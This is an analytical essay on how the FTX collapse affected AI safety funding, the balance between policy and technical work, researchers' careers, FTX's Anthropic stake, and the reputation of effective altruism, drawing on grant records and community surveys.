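Between 2022 and 2025, the number of people working on AI policy grew faster than the number doing technical safety research. Over the same years, the frontier AI companies raised billions of dollars, and many new researchers came to see them as the best places to work. Some people in the field blame the FTX collapse for part of both changes, since a researcher who loses a grant needs a new employer or a new subject. The release of ChatGPT would explain the timing equally well, and there is very little evidence to distinguish between the two explanations.

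### How losing the Future Fund could favour policy

The collapse may have pushed work toward policy by changing who assessed grants. The Future Fund's known AI recipients were mostly technical. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* reports that $6 million went to safety problems in large language models, including their production of misinformation. After the fund closed, people with such projects had to apply mainly to Open Philanthropy. It had a team for AI governance and policy, but in September 2023 it still had only one person whose main job was funding technical research. A policy group was presumably more likely than a technical one to find someone there with time to read its proposal.

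Theorists look the most exposed. "Agent foundations", the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them, is some of the most speculative work in the field. According to Todd, most of it fell below Open Philanthropy's funding bar. The 2025 headcount lists only three active groups devoted to it, which together have eight of the 620 technical FTEs. Two of the three date from 2022 or 2023, though, so new groups could still get funding.

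The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been the largest agent foundations group, with about ten FTEs. The headcount lists its technical side as closed in 2024 and the institute as an advocacy organisation with five FTEs from that year. This shift fits the argument, but a shortage of money probably didn't cause it, since the institute received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin in 2021.

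### Grants by type of work

Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety research, excluding evaluations, which test what AI models can do, fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023. The projection for 2024 was $10.8 million, 83% less than in 2022. These figures come from *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding*, which uses Open Philanthropy's public grant records to separate policy grants from other AI grants, then divides the others by research area.

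Evaluations took 68% of the technical money recorded for 2024, mostly through one call for proposals on benchmarks. They are technical work, but governments are among their main users. Coefficient Giving says national AI safety institutes have adopted two benchmarks it helped fund, Cybench for cybersecurity and LAB-Bench for biology. Part of the technical budget had therefore moved closer to policy while still being counted as technical. The analysis ends with the worry that good tests might show when a dangerous system has appeared without preventing anyone from building it.

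The 83% drop is probably overstated, because the last figure was projected from an incomplete year. Open Philanthropy itself reported roughly $50 million for 2024, about half of it for tests of AI agents. Using the other half, about $25 million, as the last figure would make the drop 60%. The sorting also took only a few hours, relied mostly on the grants' names, and contains errors, as acknowledged in the analysis. Multi-year grants could have inflated the 2022 figure too. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million over five years.

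Even a 60% drop amounts to $37 million a year, slightly more than the Future Fund awarded to AI safety in total. If all the Future Fund's AI grants went to technical research other than evaluations, the two funders together gave this work about $94 million in 2022 and $25 million in 2024. Researchers had good reason to feel that technical work had lost its backers.

But more than half of that loss came from Open Philanthropy, which was still solvent. The higher funding bar it set after the collapse may have contributed, though that alone doesn't explain why technical work suffered more than other work. Open Philanthropy mainly cited trouble hiring technical grantmakers and disappointment with earlier results. Todd, who had no part in those decisions, also cited hiring and thought the funder was probably underfunding technical nonprofits.

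The analysis also gives no totals for the policy grants it separates out, so it can't show whether policy gained the funding that technical research lost. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the Future Fund's AI grants by type, either. The available records show only that technical grants fell after FTX collapsed.

The fall didn't last. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's technical team gave $157 million, two and a half times the 2022 figure, although the 2025 total includes evaluations.

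### Who employs the new policy staff

Non-technical staff rose from a quarter of the field in 2022 to 45% in 2025, according to the two headcounts. Some of this growth may be due to how staff were counted. In the later list, 294 of the 489 non-technical FTEs work at organisations that already existed at the end of 2022, but the earlier count put the whole category at about 100. Those organisations may have grown, but they are unlikely to have all tripled in size, so the first count probably missed many of their staff.

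The remaining 195 FTEs are at organisations that began in 2023 or later. Of these, 85 are at three public bodies, with 50 at the European AI Office, 25 at the UK's AI Security Institute and 10 at its American counterpart. Governments pay for these jobs and created most of them in response to the policy events of 2023, so the loss of a charitable fund can't have caused them. The next largest organisation, with 20 FTEs, is Pause AI, a campaign group that started in the year of the pause letter.

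FTX's collapse could still have affected who applied. A technical researcher who lost a grant in November 2022 might have been more willing to take a government job a year later. But two graduates quoted in a MATS alumni survey did not mention money as a reason for their interest in policy. One was considering AI governance because so few people in it had technical knowledge, and the other already worked on AI policy in the US government and wanted to stay.

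Policy work grew around the time the Future Fund was lost, but there is no good evidence that one caused the other. ChatGPT is the better explanation, because it also accounts for jobs in places where effective altruists never had much money to offer, such as China, which has two of the new organisations listed.

### Political money and access

The collapse could also have held policy work back. Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake* reports that Bankman-Fried donated some of his customers' money to political campaigns, and that his fortune had given him "tremendous influence in business and politics".

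Other donors in the field could not easily replace this kind of money. Todd lists political campaigns among the things Good Ventures doesn't fund, because foundations can't contribute to them. Moskovitz and Tuna could still give as individuals, but they couldn't use the grantmaking staff and budget that supported other parts of the field. AI was barely an election issue in 2022, so the field's main loss was what Bankman-Fried might have spent in 2024 and 2026, when AI mattered much more to politicians. The field would have lost most of that spending even if FTX had shrunk without fraud (counterfactual C).

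The effect of the fraud itself is harder to trace. Officials had an obvious reason to avoid people connected with Bankman-Fried, but the best-known case suggests that groups that had taken his money or called themselves effective altruist did not find meetings harder to get. The Center for AI Safety had taken FTX money, yet the heads of leading AI companies signed its extinction statement six months after the bankruptcy. By the end of 2024, Todd credited the center and its political arm with some of the bigger successes in AI policy. He was already convinced of their value, having just helped to recommend $2.7 million for them, but they would be unlikely to have had such successes if officials had refused to meet them.

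Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy makes grants for AI governance and policy, gave a similar account of the same period. He credited most of the concrete progress, such as the network of AI safety institutes and the export controls on chips, to dozens of people who had worked for years mostly out of public view. He also said that many of his grantees, including fellows from Horizon, which places people with technical knowledge in US policy jobs, regularly dealt with Republicans. Muehlhauser funds the people whose work he was describing, but officials clearly kept taking advice from groups with effective altruist money.

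Neither example shows how often officials turned away groups connected to effective altruism. Groups rarely announce that an official has declined to meet them, and ChatGPT made governments so eager for advice on AI that some groups could have gained access overall but still had less than they would have had without the FTX collapse. A fair test would compare them with policy groups that had no connection to effective altruism, but no one appears to have done this.

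### Groups on the political right

Access to Republicans became more important in November 2024, when the party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. By then Good Ventures had stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks. Todd gives the Foundation for American Innovation as an example. Coefficient Giving conceded a year later that some conservative groups might do influential work on AI and still be a poor fit for its main donor. It argued that such groups do better with money from donors who are visibly on the right, because a policy group's funding affects who listens to it. That is one reason it usually advises policy donors on their separate giving instead of pooling their money.

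Around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser answered complaints about this on the EA Forum. He confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, although the boundaries were fuzzy and might move. But he denied that a lack of money was holding the work back, saying that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such groups to other donors, who had millions or perhaps tens of millions of dollars available. He said his team had searched for years and found only a few projects that looked good enough at reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and that anyone who wanted to start one should apply.

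His critics replied that people decide what to start partly based on who will fund it. If the field's largest donor is known to have little interest in funding conservative groups, fewer people will found them, and grantmakers will find few to fund. One critic also thought Muehlhauser's team had never met most of the people who could do this work. This critic knew of one or two projects that had found money elsewhere, and thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been slightly unhelpful. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had judged those projects weak.

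Muehlhauser's evidence can't settle this. He knows how many good proposals reached his team, but both sides expect that number to be small. They disagree about how many there would have been if the main donor had welcomed them for years. Good Ventures' partial reopening to right-of-centre AI policy in October 2025 provides a test. Applications should have risen over the following year if its reluctance had put founders off, and stayed about the same if good founders were simply rare. Neither Open Philanthropy nor anyone else seems to have published the numbers.

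Policy groups may have been less exposed to one donor's preferences than technical researchers were, which might have helped them grow while technical grants were falling. In the same discussion, a critic estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser disputed this, particularly for his own team, and the critic agreed that the share for AI policy could be much lower.

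FTX played at most an indirect part in this. A surviving Future Fund would have given conservative groups another place to apply, but it is unclear whether it would have funded them. It would probably not have helped with a similar problem abroad, where Todd thought there were more than 20 think tanks, many of them unwilling to appear influenced by an American organisation. Money from Bankman-Fried would have had the same drawback.

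### Where researchers went

The collapse could have pushed researchers toward frontier AI companies because an independent researcher who loses a grant needs an income, and those companies can pay much more. People who had never applied to the Future Fund might also have seen what happened to those who had and decided that living on grants was too risky.

Nobody appears to have tracked what the Future Fund's individual grantees went on to do. Open Philanthropy's career-change grants show that some had to change their plans, but not what they did instead. The closest substitute is information on people who went through MATS, many of whom faced the same choice between grants and jobs.

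| Group | When asked | Responses | Independent research | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four cohorts, winter 2021–22 to summer 2023 | Early to mid-2024 | 72 | 29% | Not counted separately |
| Extension programme, spring 2024 | By December 2024 | About 18 | 33% | No clear case among those aiming for one |
| Cohorts from summer 2023 to 2025 | Third quarter of 2025 | 106 | Not given | 81%, but unreliable |

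The 2024 survey is the most useful because it covers people who graduated before and after the collapse in November 2022. Of the 72 people who answered, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently. The 49% includes safety jobs at frontier AI companies, which MATS said it would look into separately. Only one person was working on making AI more capable. Fewer than half of the graduates answered. The published results also combine all four cohorts, so they can't be used to compare people who graduated before the collapse with those who graduated after it.

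The survey does show that independent research survived, as more than a quarter of these graduates were still doing it well over a year after FTX failed. Some of them disliked it. One called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another, who had applied for safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful. That is the best direct evidence for the claim that insecure funding pushed people towards employers, but the stress came from the grants being short, and they were also short before the collapse. A third graduate was about to pause a PhD and join Anthropic. This person wanted to work on frontier models and influence the company's safety policies, and also mentioned career prospects and savings, but not losing a grant.

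*MATS Spring 2024 extension retrospective* covers a smaller group, who stayed for several more months of research after the main programme. Five months after the programme, a third of them were independent, 22% were studying for PhDs and 17% had no job. These percentages fit a group of about 18. Most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but there was no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding.

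These results weaken the claim more than the first survey does. If the companies were turning away trained applicants in 2024, the number of safety researchers they employed depended on how many jobs they created. A researcher who lost a grant and got one of those jobs usually took it from another applicant. The collapse could then have changed who worked at the companies and reduced the number of independent researchers, with little effect on the size of the companies' teams. The main exception would be an experienced researcher for whom a company created a job.

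The 2025 figures from MATS seem to contradict this, but they probably count something broader than jobs at frontier AI companies. They put between half and all of the respondents from each cohort at these companies, with no steady trend across cohorts. But the same survey puts at least half of the respondents at other AI safety organisations, and few people have two full-time jobs. It also lists all 18 respondents from the most recent cohort as working at a frontier company, along with all four from what appears to be the spring 2024 extension, where the retrospective had found no clear successes. MATS also warns that its respondents are skewed towards successful graduates. Even if the figures were right, the breakdown starts with a summer 2023 cohort, too late to show a change in 2022.

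### Pay and places at the companies

The companies could attract safety researchers with high pay whether or not FTX collapsed. In summer 2023, MATS paid its trainees $4,800 a month, or $57,600 a year. By rough estimates from about the same time, the median salary for safety staff was $200,000 at DeepMind, $290,000 at OpenAI and $360,000 at Anthropic. These salaries were roughly 3.5 to 6 times the trainees' rate, and even a generous grant from the Future Fund, had it survived, would rarely have matched them. Money wasn't everyone's main concern, though, as about 30% of the graduates MATS surveyed would have taken part without any stipend.

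The companies also had the most capable models and the computing power to experiment on them. Both became more valuable as the field moved from theory to research on large language models, and ChatGPT is a much better explanation for that change than FTX's bankruptcy.

It isn't even clear that the companies' share of the field has grown. The same rough estimates put 20 to 80 safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined, or 7% to 27% of the 300 technical researchers in the 2022 headcount. In the 2025 headcount, the three companies have 85 of 620 technical FTEs, or 14%, so their share could have halved or doubled. Both sets of figures involve a lot of guesswork, and the later one probably misses people whose safety work isn't obvious from outside.

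The evidence that FTX's collapse drove researchers into the frontier AI companies consists of a few individuals who found grants stressful and a pay gap that existed regardless of the collapse. The collapse plausibly affected some careers, and former grantees could probably name cases. For the field as a whole, the evidence shows only that the companies were hiring while many independent researchers were short of money.

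### FTX's stake in Anthropic

FTX did help one frontier AI company grow, but only before the collapse. It invested $500 million in Anthropic, almost 16 times what the Future Fund awarded to AI safety. ABI dates the investment to 2021, while Mint's *Sam Bankman-Fried says AI has 25% chance of destroying humanity* places the funding round in April 2022. The parties may have agreed the deal before the round was complete.

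In October 2026, Bankman-Fried explained the purchase in a prison interview with The Economist (also published in Hindustan Times as *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts*). He said Anthropic had been promising but far from certain to succeed, and had stood out because it took seriously its duty to have a good effect on the world. He was seeking a pardon at the time and had good reason to present himself as high-minded, but his explanation is consistent with his other spending on AI.

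According to Minfin's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026), FTX's investment originally bought 13.56% of Anthropic. Anthropic then issued new shares to other investors, which reduced FTX's stake to about 7.8% by early 2024. That February, a Delaware bankruptcy court allowed the FTX estate to sell its shares, after a compromise with a group of customers who had objected.

The estate sold the shares in two stages. In March 2024, The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reported, citing court documents, that 24 buyers would take 29.5 million shares, or about $30 each. An Abu Dhabi investment company took more than half of these for about $500 million. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, spent $100 million. Funds managed by Fidelity bought 1.5 million shares. The Block gives the total for these as $50 million, but Blockworks'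 *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* gives over $44 million, which fits the price the others paid. The estate reportedly refused to sell to Saudi investors.

About two months later, the estate sold the remaining 15 million shares. crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m* reports that the price was again $30 a share and that the largest buyer was the investment firm G Squared, which bought 4.5 million shares for about $135 million. The two sales raised about $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid, and the estate used the money to repay creditors.

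The estate's sale price looks very low now. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, and Minfin reports a calculation that FTX's former stake was worth $43.3 billion at the end of the first day, 32 times what the estate received. The calculation works only if each share from 2024 has since become ten. Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) reports that the share price fell 8.5% the next day, which would reduce the stake's value to just under $40 billion. The Economist's much higher figure of $160 billion seems to be 8% of a $2 trillion valuation, which ignores the shares Anthropic has issued since 2024. The estate could hardly have waited for any of these prices, because it had creditors to repay and no way of knowing that Anthropic would do so well.

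### Did the bankruptcy change Anthropic's course?

The collapse probably changed very little for Anthropic. The company kept the money FTX had invested, and the buyers of FTX's shares in 2024 paid the bankruptcy estate, so the sale neither raised money for Anthropic nor cost it any. Head Topics calls the fate of the shares "an odd quirk of history" from the company's point of view.

Anthropic lost a possible source of further investment in FTX, but it soon found larger ones. Besides Amazon's investment of up to $4 billion, Google agreed in October 2023 to invest up to $2 billion, as ABI notes. Together that was as much as 12 times FTX's original investment, less than a year after the bankruptcy. Training frontier models had become so expensive that Anthropic would almost certainly have needed backers as large as Amazon and Google, despite their commercial demands, even if it hadn't lost a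 sympathetic investor. OpenAI, which hadn't lost a comparable backer, agreed to take $10 billion from Microsoft in the same year.

The bankruptcy did change who owned part of Anthropic. The Abu Dhabi firm bought 37% of FTX's Anthropic shares, about 2.9% of the company at the time, and Blockworks connects the firm to Mubadala, which has ties to the emirate's government. A stake that small is unlikely to determine what Anthropic does, and nothing suggests that it has.

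The sale may have mattered more to the charities than to Anthropic. If Bankman-Fried had kept the stake until November 2026 and then given it away as he had promised, the gift would have been worth about 40 times the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving's staff expected to grant for AI that year. But so little of his wealth was in cash that he might well have sold the stake or borrowed against it long before then. The investors who bought the shares had not promised to give them away, and the field now looks to Anthropic's staff for donations funded by the company's rise in value.

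## Did the damage to reputation and trust last?

By most public measures, effective altruism shrank or stopped growing after FTX failed, and it did not clearly grow again until 2025. Its members' satisfaction fell and then mostly recovered. AI safety shared many of the movement's donors and staff, but by 2023 it also had its own public audience, and there is little sign that the scandal kept people away from the field.

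### EA activity before and after the collapse

The fullest early record is *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, published in October 2023 under the pseudonym AnonymousEAForumAccount. Most of its figures came from two public dashboards, those of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, courses and forum, and EA Funds, a group of donation funds that includes the LTFF.

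| Measure | Before November 2022 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly donors to EA Funds | Above the previous year's level every month since records began | About 10% below the previous year in early 2023, 20% below by September |
| Donations to EA Funds | Record year in 2021, lower in 2022 | January to September 2023 was 23% below 2022 |
| New pledges to give away income | Rising, with spikes after publicity | About 70% lower in 2023 |
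| Newsletter subscribers | Gaining 289 a month | Losing 153 a month |
| Visits to the website's introduction to EA | Fairly steady from 2017 | Lowest on record by mid-2023 |
| Forum users logging in each month | Up 143% in the year to October 2022 | Flat in the year to August 2023 |
| People taking online courses | More than in 2021 | Mostly fewer than in 2022 |

Some measures held up. Attendance in 2023 rose at the main London conference and fell at the San Francisco one, but both had changed venue, so neither change is strong evidence of FTX's effect. At 80,000 Hours, web traffic, newsletter sign-ups, podcast listening and applications for career advice all dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered in the third quarter. The writer had initially left the charity out for lack of data, but accepted after its staff supplied some that FTX didn't seem to have had a big impact there.

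The other figures are less independent of each other than they look. Many subscribers found the newsletter through the website's introduction, so a drop in visits would also have reduced sign-ups. CEA's Angelina Li also found a bug in the newsletter data, and once it was fixed, the number of subscribers had been level since mid-2023, not falling. Li's comparison of 14 organisations found that the number of people encountering EA grew by 73% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. Growth slowed sharply, but 30% was the rate CEA had historically aimed for.

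### FTX or falling wealth?

One reader objected that high inflation and the fall in cryptocurrency prices could also explain why people gave less. The writer replied that the timing didn't fit. Bitcoin had lost about two thirds of its value between November 2021 and October 2022, and US inflation had been high since the spring of 2021, yet the number of EA Funds donors kept rising until the month after the bankruptcy. Many of the declines were also in activities that don't involve money, such as reading a forum.

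This argument is good on the number of donors but weaker on the size of their gifts. Luke Freeman, who ran Giving What We Can, the charity that collects the pledges, agreed that new pledges and donors fell sharply in mid-November. But he said large donations had been shrinking since early 2022, because many of his biggest donors had made their money in technology or finance.

The timing argument also can't rule out other causes that began around the same time as the collapse. MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book about longtermism, in August 2022 with a large publicity campaign, so some of the later decline in web traffic was a return to normal. Organisations also cut their outreach. The board overseeing Giving What We Can told it to pause its campaigns during the giving season, usually its best time of year, as part of the legal response to FTX. 80,000 Hours spent very little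 on marketing in the last quarter of 2022. Other scandals in the movement followed in early 2023, including a sexual misconduct case and an argument over the purchase of a historic abbey as a conference venue.

The campaigns were still paused because of FTX, but the pauses are little evidence of whether people had lost faith in EA. Freeman thought the more lasting problem was that committed members, including well-known ones, had become less willing to recommend the pledge to others.

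ChatGPT should have raised the figures. Another reader argued that a forecaster in September 2022 who knew how much attention AI risk would get in 2023 would have predicted unusually fast growth for EA, so even flat figures implied a loss. That argument assumes people worried about AI would still have entered the field through EA, which many of them no longer needed to do by 2023.

The evidence supports blaming FTX for much of the drop in pledges and donors, and for at least some of the stall in forum use. Nobody seems to have published a formal time-series analysis of whether each measure changed more in November 2022 than its earlier trend and seasonal pattern would predict.

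### Trust inside the movement

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that regularly surveys the EA community, added questions about FTX in December 2022, and 1,312 people answered them. Their average satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being at the start of November. Of the respondents, 31% had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders or public figures, and 38% said they were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public. More said the crisis had given them concerns about EA's central organisations (58%) than about its principles (25%).

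A drop of half a point is larger than it sounds because the scores rarely vary much, as people who are very unhappy with a community tend to leave it and stop answering its surveys. Among 951 people who rated their satisfaction both before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower score afterwards and 4% gave a higher one. The survey closed before most of the 2023 scandals.

Rethink Priorities ran a smaller follow-up a year later, from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024, with 398 respondents. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 just after the collapse, and trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly further. Over the year, 39% had become less engaged and 29% more engaged, and 46% wanted the community to change more in response to FTX than it already had. Respondents remembered being less satisfied after the collapse than they had reported at the time, possibly because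 they were thinking of a low point in early 2023, when more details had come out.

By the next full survey, in 2024, the average was back up to 7.11. It had been 7.26 in 2020, and *EA Survey 2022* gives 7.16 for 2022, mixing answers from before and after the bankruptcy. The decline from 2020 to 2024 is not statistically significant. Some of the recovery may reflect who answered. People who had joined in 2024 averaged 7.55, those who had joined before 2010 averaged 6.25, and anyone who had left in disgust was missing. The latest published figures on trust in leaders seem to be from the follow-up, so it is less clear whether trust also recovered.

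### What outsiders noticed

Most people outside effective altruism (EA) had not heard of it, so the collapse could hardly have lowered their opinion of it. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, which CEA staff compiled in June 2023, reports interviews with university students over the winter of the collapse. Of the 233 who had come across EA, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In a survey of the US public, about 1% of those who knew of EA mentioned FTX. In May 2023, organisers of university EA groups rated their worry about their image on campus at 3.8 out of 10. Only two organisers brought up FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

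The questions probably missed some of the damage. Interviewers asked students what they thought EA meant and where they had first heard of it, and a student could answer both without mentioning a scandal that had lowered their opinion of EA. The interviews also took place before Bankman-Fried's trial in autumn 2023, which put him back in the news.

Polling after the trial doesn't show a public backlash either. Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 US adults between July and September 2024. *Pulse 2024* estimates that fewer than 1% of US adults knew what EA was by the stricter of two tests. Among those who did, 51% felt positive about it and 38% negative. By the looser test, 2% knew of it, of whom 70% felt positive and 22% negative. The stricter result is rough, because 1% of the sample is only about 50 people. Nine respondents alluded to FTX when they explained what EA was, and all nine felt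 negative about EA. The scandal seems to have done real harm to EA's reputation among people who knew of both EA and FTX, but there were very few of them.

For AI safety, the general public's opinion matters less than the opinions of machine-learning researchers, technology workers and government officials. One reader of the June 2023 compilation suggested surveying machine-learning researchers and technology workers, who were more likely to know about EA and might think much worse of it. Ben West, then CEA's interim head, knew of no plans to do so, and no such survey seems to have appeared since. West had heard that people in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, but he suspected that EA members working in policy overestimated how much anyone else there cared.

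### Did it reach AI safety?

In the December 2022 survey, members of the EA community who cared most about AI risk and other longtermist causes expressed less concern about EA's organisations and leaders after the collapse than other members did, and were less likely to say they would avoid associating with EA. This is slightly surprising, since their causes had lost the most money. In 2024, people who gave AI risk a higher priority were still more satisfied with the community than others.

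Fundraisers saw a similar difference. CEA's best guess in June 2023 was that, apart from the loss of FTX's own money, donations to specific causes had hardly suffered, while fundraising for the EA community had suffered mildly to moderately. One organisation reported more interest from donors. These were impressions from people who raised money for EA groups, but they fit the continued growth of AI safety in 2023.

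Some students may have switched from effective altruism (EA) to AI safety. According to the Longterm Wiki, which summarises a forum discussion from February 2024, the number of people completing introductory EA courses in the Netherlands fell 27%, from 291 in 2022 to 212 in 2023. Organisers said that students' interest was moving towards AI safety. If this was common, some of the people EA lost went to AI safety, and the scandal may not have been the reason, since a student who had just tried ChatGPT could now join an AI safety course without first hearing the case for EA.

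The field also began recruiting separately from EA before FTX collapsed, so the collapse could not have caused that change. MATS, which trains new safety researchers, ran its first cohort in the winter of 2021–22, most of a year before the bankruptcy. The collapse may have made such programmes more attractive to people who disliked the EA name, but ChatGPT brought the programmes a much larger audience that had never heard of EA.

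The best evidence that people stopped using the name "EA" comes from Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey. At the end of 2023, 31% of respondents said they had stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its ideas and projects. Another 15% said they had temporarily stopped promoting EA, and 6% had stopped permanently. The published results don't show how many of them worked on AI safety, and nobody appears to have counted how many safety organisations removed EA from their websites or job adverts. An organisation trying to recruit ordinary machine-learning engineers or advise a government would also have had reasons unrelated to FTX to avoid the label in 2023.

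In 2025, embarrassment about the EA name was still common enough for a CEA employee to write a popular April Fools' post about people who call themselves "EA-adjacent". One reader told the employee that she had avoided applying for anything that would put EA on her CV. After reading the post, she changed her mind and applied to CEA.

### The dispute over OpenAI's board

Like the FTX collapse, OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023 could have made AI safety researchers wary of effective altruism (EA). OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Commentators linked some of the directors to EA, and many blamed the movement for nearly wrecking the company. For people working on AI, this could have been a stronger reason than FTX to avoid the EA label.

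The OpenAI board dispute can't explain the declines of late 2022 and 2023, because the October study was already out when the board acted. The follow-up survey began less than four weeks after the dispute. Of the 304 respondents who gave reasons for being dissatisfied with EA, 13% (roughly 40 people) cited FTX as very important and 4% (about 12) cited OpenAI. People tend to give more weight to recent events, so the gap was probably larger than these figures suggest.

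Respondents objected more often to how EA chose its causes (22%) or to its leadership (20%) than to either of these, and 16% thought it paid too much attention to AI and other existential risks. So some of the strain between EA and AI safety came from people who wanted EA to be less involved with AI, and had little to do with protecting AI safety from EA's reputation.

The survey reached only people who were still in touch with the movement. The order could easily be reversed among employees of AI companies, who had watched one of the largest nearly fall apart. The 31% who had stopped saying "EA" weren't asked to choose between the two events, and some of them may have been reacting to both.

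### The break-up of Effective Ventures

The clearest institutional change was the break-up of Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that served as the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, EA Funds and several smaller projects. In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that it had paid the FTX estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The law firm Mintz had reviewed tens of thousands of documents and messages and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. The charities didn't publish the firm's detailed findings, citing confidentiality and legal privilege.

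The same announcement said that all the projects would become independent, probably within one or two years, because the events of the past year had made the disadvantages of centralisation more obvious. Giving What We Can, for example, had to pause its pledge campaigns because of problems in another part of its legal parent's business. Sharing legal liability can also cause problems when one group makes risky grants and another needs a spotless reputation.

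80,000 Hours also had reasons besides FTX to leave Effective Ventures. In *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation*, it said it wanted to reduce the financial, legal and reputational risks of depending on other groups, and to have a board and office systems that suited its own work. It had considered leaving at various times over the previous three years, and its decisive review began in May 2023, six months before the OpenAI dispute. Someone at Effective Ventures denied that pressure from the Charity Commission, the British regulator that was investigating the group, had influenced the decision. 80,000 Hours might well have left without the FTX collapse, but Effective Ventures seems much less likely to have given up all its projects at once.

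Giving What We Can left Effective Ventures in August 2024, and 80,000 Hours left in April 2025. At the start of 2026, CEA was the only project remaining, and it hoped to leave by the middle of the year. EV UK, the British half of Effective Ventures, no longer planned to take on new projects and expected to wind down in 2026 or later (EV UK, 2025).

The break-up protects these organisations from each other's legal troubles, but it did not separate AI safety from effective altruism. The three largest groups to leave all kept their links with EA, as one commenter pointed out, so escaping the name can't have been their main aim. EA Funds, including the LTFF, became part of CEA in July 2025, which for a year put one of AI safety's best-known small funders more firmly inside the movement's central organisation. AI safety and EA also share people. 80,000 Hours (2025) chose a five-member board that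 included a senior official at the UK's AI Security Institute, a former head of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and CEA's chief operating officer.

### Growth again in 2025

EA's decline continued through 2024. Conference attendance fell, as it had in 2023, and forum use and the number of EA Funds donors kept slipping. This was partly deliberate, as CEA had chosen not to pursue growth in 2024 while it rebuilt its own organisation, according to the strategy it published on the EA Forum in March 2025. CEA described the new plan as its first concerted attempt to grow the movement since FTX collapsed.

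The attempt worked better than the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had expected. CEA had aimed for growth of 7.5–10% in 2025, but the number of people using its programmes grew by 20–25%, according to its *CEA is growing again* (February 2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance at EA Global, the main conferences | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| Attendance at regional conferences | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
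| Graduates of online courses | 561 | 769 | +37% |
| Newsletter readers who clicked a link | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| Forum users who logged in | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| Forum users who read at least 20 posts and wrote something | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% |

CEA was assessing its own work, and some of the growth came from holding more events and sending more emails. Still, it says it filled its largest EA Global ever without lowering its admission standard, which would have been difficult if the EA name still put off most suitable people. The forum, where growth had stopped abruptly in November 2022, had not recovered.

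It is uncertain whether the movement has returned to its size before the collapse. Growth of 20–25% is enough to offset an earlier fall of 17–20%, but CEA describes the declines of 2023 and 2024 only as moderate. The newsletter had nearly 64,000 subscribers in early 2026, about 9% more than in September 2023. At its growth rate before FTX failed, it would have added those extra subscribers in a year and a half.

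EA's standing has stabilised too, though the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) doesn't claim credit for this. Its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) cites polling from early 2025 in which Americans familiar with EA were still mostly positive about it, much as they had been the year before. It also describes morale as significantly higher than in 2023 and 2024, with more members willing to speak up for the movement. But at the end of 2025 CEA had only three of the seven communications staff it wanted, partly because some candidates were nervous about the damage to EA's brand. CEA was also expecting Netflix to release *The Altruists*, a drama series about FTX, in 2026, which would have made the first year difficult for new communications staff.

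## Did the collapse leave the field's funding sounder?

Some people think the collapse improved AI safety's finances. They say FTX's promises had made money so plentiful that weak projects got funded, and that grantees planned around Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor whose business few of them had checked. In their view, losing him made funders choosier, led organisations to keep reserves and ask where gifts came from, and encouraged other people to start funds. Each of these claims can be at least partly tested. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 provides a second test, because charities stand to receive far more money from it than Bankman-Fried had promised.

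### Choosier funders

The LTFF and Open Philanthropy both raised their standards for grants after the collapse, and many of their earlier grants would not have met the new standards.

The share of grants that failed the higher bar doesn't measure waste, though, because funders raised their bars when money became scarcer, and a grant that failed may still have done some good. Showing that the earlier spending was wasteful would require comparing the results of grants above and below the later bar, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. A higher bar also tends to exclude speculative grants to unknown people, which rely on a few successes to make up for many failures.

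Organisations' spending on themselves offers better evidence of excess. Lightcone, for example, cut its spending by more than half and still kept both LessWrong and its campus. However, some of the saving came from pay cuts, which are weak evidence of sound finances.

### Funders that started in 2023

Five new grantmaking bodies opened in the first ten months of 2023. Meta Charity Funders supported charities that help other charities. The other four concentrated on AI or the long-term future: Lightspeed Grants, Manifund's regranting programme, the Nonlinear Network and a fund at the Foresight Institute. Excluding the Nonlinear Network, the new bodies planned to give $8.5–9.7 million that year, including $5 million from Lightspeed. That was less than a third of what the Future Fund had awarded to AI safety in half a year. Some of the money wasn't new, since Jaan Tallinn, an existing donor,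 paid for part of Lightspeed.

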